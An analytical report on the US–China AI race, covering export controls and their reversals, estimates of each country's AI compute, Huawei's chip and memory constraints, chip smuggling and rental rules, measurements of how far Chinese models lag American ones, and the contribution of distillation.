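The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls and obstructed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match the 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open or relaxed the rules, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The Chinese government has pushed them quickly into the economy and the armed forces, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI services across poorer countries. Anthropic concludes that democracies could lose much of the benefit of a better model if China put a slightly worse one to wider use.

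The paper warns that China could reach that point by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, buying chipmaking machines that the rules do not cover, and distilling American models. When the paper appeared in May, US export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, and a House bill to close that gap had not passed the Senate. Anthropic uses the scenarios to argue for a policy and assigns them no probabilities. The company also competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from rules that kept them behind.

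Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which profits from selling chips to China, called the export controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that they had driven Chinese customers to Huawei and given Chinese chipmakers more reason to improve. According to this argument, Chinese developers would keep building their software around American chips if Nvidia could sell freely. Zhang similarly argued in 2025 that the restrictions had spurred the innovations that let DeepSeek challenge American companies.

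Anthropic replies that China began spending heavily on its own chips years before the export controls, and that clever methods have not made up for the chip shortage. China's refusal to take Nvidia's H200 this year also weakens Huang's argument, because a government that turns away American chips will not become dependent on them. He could answer that the controls taught Chinese leaders not to rely on American suppliers. The dispute depends on how good Huawei's chips would be by now if the United States had never restricted exports, which nobody can observe.

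### Other autocracies and other democracies

Other autocracies should also have an edge in AI if authoritarian rule gave countries a general advantage, and democracies should do clearly better if it were a serious handicap.

| Country | Government | Record in AI | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Autocracy | Yandex and Sberbank build language models, none near the frontier | War, sanctions, emigration of programmers |
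| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Monarchies | Large data centers with American chips; the Emirates' Falcon was among the best open-weight models for a time in 2023 | Oil money, small populations, dependence on foreign chips and staff |
| Taiwan | Democracy | Fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips; no frontier model | Decades of specialisation, small home market |
| South Korea | Democracy | Makes most of the world's HBM; no frontier model | A few very large electronics groups, small home market |
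| Japan | Democracy | Makes essential chipmaking machines and materials; no frontier model | Strength in manufacturing rather than software |
| France | Democracy | Mistral builds well-known models that trail the frontier | Less capital and compute than American rivals |

Anthropic calls China the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented companies pursuing the AI frontier. Most autocracies and most democracies have none. The United States and China both have large home markets, a lot of capital and many engineers, which fits the view that resources matter more than regime type. But a large population is not enough by itself, since India has more people than China and no frontier model.

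Either side can cite Taiwan and South Korea. Robinson mentions both among the economies that grew fast under military rule with heavy government intervention. Samsung moved into advanced memory chips in 1983 under a military ruler, and Taiwan's government helped found TSMC in 1987, a few months before it ended martial law. But both companies became world leaders after their countries became democracies.

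Comparisons between countries are of limited use here because only two countries are at the frontier, one democracy and one autocracy, and they also differ in wealth, access to chips and the age of their software industries. Any of these differences could explain who is ahead. Adding the other countries in the table helps little, since none of the other autocracies is close to China in population and industry. Studies inside China are more informative when they compare similar people or companies that differ in how much they have to do with the state. Even these studies cannot show how Chinese AI would have developed under an elected government.

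### The facts in dispute

The positions imply different answers to these questions:

- How much less compute does China have, and do export controls widen the gap or help Chinese chipmakers to close it?
- How far behind are Chinese models, and how much do they owe to distillation and foreign chips?
- Which country uses AI more, and does wide use make up for a weaker model?
- Do surveillance data and police contracts improve any AI besides surveillance software?
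- Does state direction produce working data centers sooner, or more waste?
- How much do censorship and party control harm research, models and the supply of talent?
- Does power over private companies give China's armed forces better AI?

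## How much computing power each country has

The United States has roughly seven to fourteen times as much AI compute as China. The range is wide because neither government publishes an inventory of its country's AI chips. Analysts estimate the totals from sales figures, customs records and satellite images, and they count different things.

### Why the estimates differ

The newest estimate, by Epoch AI, uses customs records to track chips across borders. These records give a good idea of where chips end up because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins logic and memory into one unit, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Epoch AI added the chips China makes itself and found that 72% of the compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to its research overview, *Geopolitics of AI*.

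China received about 18% of the chips, which is larger than its share of computing power because its chips were weaker on average. The American lead is growing. An investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, puts the American share of each year's new computing power at 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, published in April 2026, was much lower. It estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. Google alone owned about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total, which implies about 20 million H100e worldwide and a little over 1 million owned by Chinese companies. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled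 chips, 660,000 H100e, would raise China's share to about 8%. The customs estimate's later date, different method, or both could explain the remaining difference from 10%.

Many people still quote an older split of 75% for the United States and 15% for China, including the bank MUFG in a newsletter, *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026). The split comes from a list of large AI clusters that Epoch AI had compiled by May 2025, which covered only a small part of the world's chips. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) warn that the Chinese entries include only verified systems and should be read as a lower bound. The list also missed a great many American chips, so China's true share was not necessarily above 15%. Estimates based on sales or shipments are a better guide.

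Chinese companies also rent compute, so none of these figures shows how much they can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include rented chips. One of its analysts added up the chips China had bought, smuggled, produced and rented. Another, Nick Corvino, worked backwards from the compute that Chinese developers would need to train and run their models. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident in the number only to within a factor of ten.

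China's official statistics use exaflops, or billions of billions of operations per second. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's "intelligent computing" capacity at 788 exaflops in mid-2025, at 16-bit precision. An H100 can perform 989 trillion such operations per second, so the conversion is:

788 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 800,000 H100e

This is somewhat less than the 1 million or so that Epoch AI thinks Chinese companies owned half a year later. The official figure is hard to check without a breakdown by chip, and officials have little reason to count smuggled hardware. Still, it does not support the idea that China has a large reserve of compute that foreign analysts have missed.

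### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Chinese companies can get more compute by making chips, importing them or renting them. Huawei is the largest Chinese maker, and Epoch AI has compared Huawei's expected 2026 production with Nvidia's.

| Production in 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Average H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
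| Total H100e | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Nvidia's 3.9-fold advantage over Huawei in the number of chips and 6.6-fold advantage in compute per chip multiply to a total advantage of about 26-fold. If Huawei made as many chips as Nvidia without improving them, it would still produce less than a sixth of Nvidia's compute.

Epoch AI's median estimate puts Huawei's output at just under 4% of Nvidia's, and the top of its range is 6%. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated about 2% for 2025 to 2027, according to *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing by the supply-chain research company WireScreen. These estimates compare two companies, not two countries. Nvidia sells worldwide, Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Huawei has Chinese competitors such as Cambricon.

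Foreign analysts have underestimated Huawei before. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) cited reports that Huawei had made 200,000 AI chips in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 in 2025. SemiAnalysis puts its shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. But even if Huawei made twice as many chips in 2026 as Epoch AI expects, it would produce less than 8% as much computing power as Nvidia.

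Of the 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI expects about 1.07 million to be from Huawei's new Ascend 950 series, rated at about 0.5 H100e each, and 430,000 to be the older Ascend 910C, rated at 0.76. The newer chips are weaker by this measure because of how Huawei has to make them.

### Lithography, yield and memory

China's difficulties in making chips start with lithography machines, which use light to print a circuit onto a silicon wafer. A finer pattern fits more transistors into the same area, so the chip can do more arithmetic. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and the company is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC, which fabricates Huawei's chips, uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which slows production and makes errors more likely. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre,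 while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030 and expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until then.

Huawei could make up for lower density with larger dies, but it would then lose more of them to defects. The yield is the fraction of dies that work. If defects are spread evenly over the wafer, it falls exponentially with the area of the die:

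yield ≈ e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

If 70% of SMIC's 137 mm² phone chip dies worked, only about 12% of 800 mm² dies, which are close to the largest size possible, would work at the same defect rate. Blablová and Rahman reported that SMIC's actual yield was below 50%, and *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a September 2026 estimate of 26% by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Both give 90% for TSMC. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC has given AI chips a fairly small part of its capacity because phone chips are better business.

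This explains why the 950 is less powerful than the 910C. Huawei built the 910C from two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. TSMC made many of these dies, which Huawei obtained through another Chinese company, Sophgo, despite the export controls. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and Huawei reduced its two dies to about 400 mm² each. At the defect rate in the example above, that reduction would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%, but each chip would do less arithmetic.

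Memory is the tightest limit in 2026. Before US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, mostly from Samsung. Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile this year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will supply only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips. Another 750,000 are 950PRs, a version of the 950 that uses slower, more plentiful memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference that reads the user's prompt, where slow memory reduces performance least.

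Huawei depends heavily on foreign and second-best memory. Without either, Epoch AI's figures put Nvidia's computing power in 2026 at nearly 200 times Huawei's, instead of 26 times. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei that year, and it gets 2.7 times as much arithmetic out of each gigabyte.

### Linking more chips together

Huawei compensates for its weak chips by connecting more of them. Because chips sit idle while data travels between them, the speed of the links matters almost as much as the speed of the chips. Nvidia's fastest links connect 72 chips in one rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips across 16 racks. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, will connect up to 8,192.

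On paper, Huawei's CloudMatrix of 384 Ascend 910Cs has about 290 H100e of computing power, compared with about 180 for a rack of 72 Nvidia B300s. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, claimed in September 2025 that the SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's coming system, as Zhang (2025) reported for the Chinese business site TMTPost. The SuperPoD would use about 114 times as many chips as the Nvidia system.

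The links between chips are harder to compare than the chips themselves. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all the chips are sending at once. Huawei cannot build a network like that for thousands of chips. Instead, it puts 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a pod and joins eight pods through a further layer of switches. Data travelling between distant chips crosses several shared connections, any of which may be congested. Huawei advertises the speed at which a chip can put data into the network, but the data may reach a distant chip more slowly.

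How much this matters depends on the workload. Many current models consist of separate "experts", of which only a few handle any given piece of text. A developer can spread the experts over a SuperPoD so that each chip holds only a few and the chips exchange only very small messages. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei's design suits this kind of model and that its engineering could narrow the gap in practice, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell by how much.

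Linking chips lets a developer use more of them on one job, but it does not increase the chips' total computing power. Each SuperPoD uses 8,192 chips from Huawei's limited production, and it needs more electricity than an Nvidia system with the same output.

### Two sites in Inner Mongolia

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the effect of these limits. In November 2026 several news outlets reported that it had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The figure comes from Epoch AI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's method.

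Cottier and Bye started with the cooling equipment on the roofs. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units in satellite images indicate how much power a building can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Moving fans leave coloured ghosts in satellite images, which helped to show that three of the four were running. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales record, allowing four months for installation, to work out which chips would be inside. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equal to about 81,000 H100e.

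The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so Horinger could have 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI also checked its power estimate of 286 megawatts against the site's electrical substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts), according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish report on the study. Both figures are reasonably close to the estimate.

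Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centers but probably not the largest. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates the capacity of another Inner Mongolia site, which ByteDance may be using, at 123,000 H100e, about a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. Growth at Horinger looks slow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 104,000 H100e there by the end of 2026, once the fourth building is running, and 141,000 in early 2028, after a fifth opens. The Ulanqab site may grow faster, to 388,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2027.

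TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in September that DeepSeek is building a data center in the same region and plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips there. At about half an H100e each, the chips would provide roughly 80,000 H100e, about as much as Horinger. The timing depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 320,000 of the 950DT in all of 2026, so DeepSeek's plan would take half of them.

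DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train models on them. The chips suit inference because, on tasks limited by memory, all 160,000 would in theory match nearly 160,000 H100s.

Training on Huawei's chips has been harder. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on them, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training.

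### The forecast to 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia before it starts to catch up. It forecasts that in 2028 Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, will produce about 1 million H100e and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Memory would account for less of the gap by then, because CXMT's expansion would cut Nvidia's advantage in usable memory from 73 times to 11, while Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte would grow from 2.7 times to 9. Huawei's next chips would be three to four years behind Nvidia's, about the same as its current ones.

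In an optimistic scenario for China, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese factories will process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, above published forecasts of 1.4 million, and devote 30% of them to HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

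The most important assumptions in this forecast are that China gets no advanced lithography machines before 2030, that CXMT expands about as fast as SemiAnalysis predicts, and that Huawei gets 65% to 75% of CXMT's HBM. The rest of that memory would go into chips by Cambricon, Alibaba and others, so the forecast is a poor guide to China as a whole. If output is measured in memory bandwidth, Huawei would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028 rather than 1%.

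In September 2026 Huawei moved its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward from the end of 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). Huawei says the 960 series will be about twice as fast as the 950. But a faster chip needs at least as much memory, and Huawei's worst shortage over the next two years will be of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

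Others doubt the forecast for broader reasons. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, claimed in 2025 that China was "right behind us" in chips, when he wanted permission to sell more there. Heffernan, who runs a financial news site, accepts that Chinese chips are years behind but argues that energy will decide the contest and that China has plenty of it. But he also estimates that the chips Huawei has made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data center capacity by the end of 2026. If so, more power stations would not give China more computing power at present.

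Epoch AI itself raises the strongest reason for doubt. Nvidia's software became good because leading developers pushed it to its limits and exposed its faults. A shortage of Nvidia chips now forces Chinese developers to do the same for Huawei's software, and they may be more willing than American companies to share what they learn. Huawei is also developing a way to stack layers of logic, which would raise density without better lithography, but it does not plan to use the method in AI chips until 2030. Nvidia expects to stack its own, denser dies in 2028.

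### Export controls and their reversals

The United States first restricted sales to particular companies, including Huawei in 2019. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting sales of chips to any buyer in China based on the chips' performance. Nvidia responded with the H800, a modified chip that stayed just under the limits.

In October 2023 BIS changed the limits. It also began to require licences for sales of controlled chips to companies with headquarters in China, even for delivery elsewhere, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia responded again, this time with the H20. Its Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth, equal to about 220,000 H100e. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM, which caused Huawei's present shortage.

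In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, which halted sales. Huang lobbied President Trump, warning that Nvidia would lose $5.5 billion, and in July the US government agreed to let sales resume. The Chinese government then restricted purchases of the H20.

The United States also loosened its controls on the more powerful H200. Until January 2026, officials by default refused applications to sell it to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with a case-by-case review. According to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a seller must show, among other conditions, that the compute it sends to China will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the rule could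 let up to a million chips into China, and that these would provide about four times as much compute as all the AI chips China could make in 2026.

Those chips would have changed the national totals more than anything Huawei can do this year, but the Chinese government in effect refused them to protect the market for domestic chips. In May 2026 Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had "really largely conceded" China to its competitors. Some of China's compute shortage is therefore Beijing's choice, and American controls alone do not explain the gap since mid-2025.

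### Smuggled chips

China has probably obtained more compute through smuggling than from the H20. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled compute totaled 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of all the compute in China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

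Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it listed every case from indictments and news investigations in which chips had left legal supply chains. These cases totaled about 282,000 H100e, most of it from two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a company that passed much of it on to China. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI reduced the total, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases. It guessed that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, within a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy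 with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

In China, journalists have found dozens of dealers who sell banned chips fairly openly, since the trade is not illegal there. Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave a median of 700,000. It then averaged these simulations with those for the export end, with more weight on the export simulations, and got 660,000.

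The agreement between the two results is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on guesses with wide ranges and include some of the same cases. The estimated total depends most on how much smuggling investigators have detected. It is not far above the known cases if they have found 80% of smuggling, but several times larger than the known cases if they have found 10%. Two earlier estimates, by CNAS and ChinaTalk, were somewhat lower but well within Epoch AI's range.

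China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers the gap consistent with smuggling, though it does not prove it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy with links to Megaspeed, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites the technology site TechCrunch.

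### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips have been able to rent them in other countries, which is simpler than smuggling. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips after the 2023 rule. Data centers there sold computing time to Chinese customers. In May 2026 BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but this applied to buying chips, not renting them.

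The amount of compute China rents is the least certain number in this comparison, because cloud companies have not had to disclose who their customers are. Epoch AI's figures for owned and smuggled chips add up to about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, while ChinaTalk's total, which also includes rented chips, is 2.8 million. Rented chips might explain the difference, but the uncertainty about smuggling is large enough to account for nearly all of it.

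Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data center anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the data center will provide a large amount of compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company. The rule also applies to chips already in place if their owner starts renting them to such a company, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

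Without a licence, a Chinese company can still rent chips from a data center up to a limit of 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic has 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s. Horinger has more than a hundred times as much compute. A company might still get plenty of chips for inference by renting under the limit from many unconnected data centers, but it cannot easily train a large model on chips scattered this way.

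BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. The limit on renting chips does not apply to recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products. A company like ByteDance, which runs both recommender systems and language models, could therefore rent chips for the former and use them for the latter if nobody checks.

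Lawyers disagree with BIS about whether the rule is new. BIS says its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and that BIS had asked Congress for the power to regulate it. That history would help anyone who challenged the rule in court.

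Analysts at Gavekal, a research firm, expect the licensing rule to constrain Chinese AI companies sharply, though how sharply will depend on enforcement. They think Beijing may tolerate some of the harm if the rule speeds up the switch to Chinese chips. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so no estimate of China's compute reflects the rule yet.

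## How the gap in computing power shows up in the models

China has roughly a tenth as much compute as the United States, yet its best models are only months behind. Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and that the best Chinese model trailed by seven months on average. Estimates from the second half of 2026 put the gap at between about one month and seven months.

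A large gap in compute can produce only a short lag between the two countries' models because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer chips. Chinese developers also learn from American models, and people disagree about how far behind they would be if they could not.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into its Capabilities Index. The index assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the model's ability, the test's difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones:

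expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Fitting this equation to all the scores at once gives each model a single number, even if the models were given different tests. For each day, Epoch AI calculated how long it had been since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting models within one point of each other as equal. The lag was 14 months when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, in May 2024, and has been as short as four months.

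Later estimates often compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, then by far the largest open-weight model, and the commentator scaling01 (2026) measured its lag on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated the lag of open-weight models from data on how long a task a model can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October Epoch AI compared the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In December Sebastian Raschka,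 a machine learning researcher, calculated the lag of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro using scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models.

| What was compared | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, Epoch AI's index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI's index | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
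| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis's index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Open-weight and closed models, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis's index | December 2026 | 3 |

According to NDTV, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months in 2025. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

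Stanford University's AI Index measures the gap by user preference rather than time. In March 2026, the best American model was rated 2.7% higher than the best Chinese model on a site where people choose between two anonymous answers. These ratings work like chess ratings. If the top models were rated near 1,500, a 2.7% lead would be about 40 points, and users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is close to a tie, but most users' questions are too easy to show which model is better at hard problems.

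### Why the estimates differ

Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on Artificial Analysis's index and about five months behind on Epoch AI's because the two indexes give weight to different abilities. scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, and regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. Kimi K3 is very good at such tasks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model that was already seven months old. This weakness counts for more in Epoch AI's index, which takes the difficulty of each test into account.

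The measured lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI estimated a lag of four months for early 2026, counting an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. The lag was six months when the open-weight model had to have the higher score.

Estimates of the lag also depend on when they are made. The lag grows until the next Chinese release and then drops suddenly, so an estimate from just after a release understates the usual lag. At the start of September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed one on Artificial Analysis's index. Tom's Hardware reports that by late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis changed its tests between those dates, which explains some of the increase in the gap, but American models also improved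 quickly. Raschka's three-month lag is compatible with an 18-point deficit if American models gained those points in about three months.

Published tests may overstate how capable Chinese models are. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. Most indexes also leave out how much compute a model needs to get its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and rivals may get similar results from smaller models. Mozilla's suggested setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips, which limits how many customers a developer short of chips can serve.

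All these estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are today. People who worry about a particular American model want to know how long China will take to match it, which can be longer. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the first measure, but projected from the trend that Chinese models would take 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

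### Models that the public cannot use

The estimates in the table also count from public release, and American companies often have stronger unreleased models. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are a personal estimate that nobody outside the companies can check.

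Kimi K3's apparent success in July shows how much unreleased models can matter when comparing the two countries. scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had already finished GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 and were holding them back because they were unsure how the US government would treat such powerful models. Both have since come out. If that suspicion was right, Chinese developers had nearly caught up with the models American companies were selling but were considerably further behind the ones those companies had already built.

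### From a gap in compute to a lag in months

A simple formula shows how a gap in compute becomes a lag. Suppose an American company trains a model with an amount of compute C, and that the compute needed for the same ability falls g-fold each year as methods improve. After t years, anyone can build an equally good model with C ÷ gᵗ. A rival with only C ÷ R can therefore do it once gᵗ equals R, which gives:

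lag in months = 12 × ln R ÷ ln g

Because the formula uses the logarithm of R, even a large increase in the compute gap adds little to the lag. If g is 16, a rival with a sixteenth of the compute is 12 months behind, and one with half that much is only 15 months behind.

The requirement falls quickly. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek used about a fifth as much compute to train R1, released in January 2025, as OpenAI had used for GPT-4 in 2023, and R1 was much better. But estimates of g vary widely. The standard estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about 3. It covers only pre-training, from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. It put g at 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the results for different levels of ability.

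For a 16-fold gap, the predicted lag is about 30 months if g is 3, 12 months if g is 16 and 8 months if g is 60. The MIRI analysis estimates that g will be about 20 for the coming year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 200. That range corresponds to a lag of 6 to 48 months.

The formula assumes that the rival's compute stays the same. If it grows h-fold a year, the lag is 12 × ln R ÷ ln(g × h). With g at 16 and compute growing 2.6-fold a year, as the world's total recently did, the lag from a 16-fold gap falls from 12 months to 9.

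Comparing each country's best model treats each country as if it trained one model with all its chips. In practice, a developer needs only enough chips for one good training run, and even a country with few chips can gather that many in one place. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls therefore affect a whole industry more than any single training run. The comparison shows little of that wider effect.

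### How much distillation contributes

American companies say that Chinese developers stay close partly by distilling American models. DeepSeek showed that the technique works by training a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a popular mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

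Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations of distillation. In February 2026 it said that three Chinese companies had collected 16 million exchanges with its models, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September it said that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. According to ChinaTalk, Alibaba accounted for 151 million exchanges, which focused on software engineering and long tasks. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation (Toner 2026).

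The Institute for Progress tried to estimate how much the messages improved the models, which their number alone does not show. According to ChinaTalk's account of the analysis, the institute estimated that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It inferred from the past relation between compute and ability that this gap should produce a lag of 13 months. It then used evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1 to estimate that distillation shortens the lag by 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are very close to the measured lag.

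In the simple formula, a 13-month lag corresponds to a g of about 13. Other values would change the conclusion a great deal if one credited distillation with the whole difference between the predicted lag and an actual lag of 6.5 months:

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Predicted lag for a 16-fold gap | Months credited to distillation | Share of predicted lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 months | 24 | 79% |
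| 13 | 13 months | 6.5 | 50% |
| 16 | 12 months | 5.5 | 46% |
| 60 | 8 months | 1.6 | 20% |

If American companies' unreleased models add two months to the actual lag, distillation's share falls to 29% when g is 16 and to zero when g is 60. The claim that distillation accounts for half of the predicted lag therefore depends on the value of g, which researchers know only very roughly.

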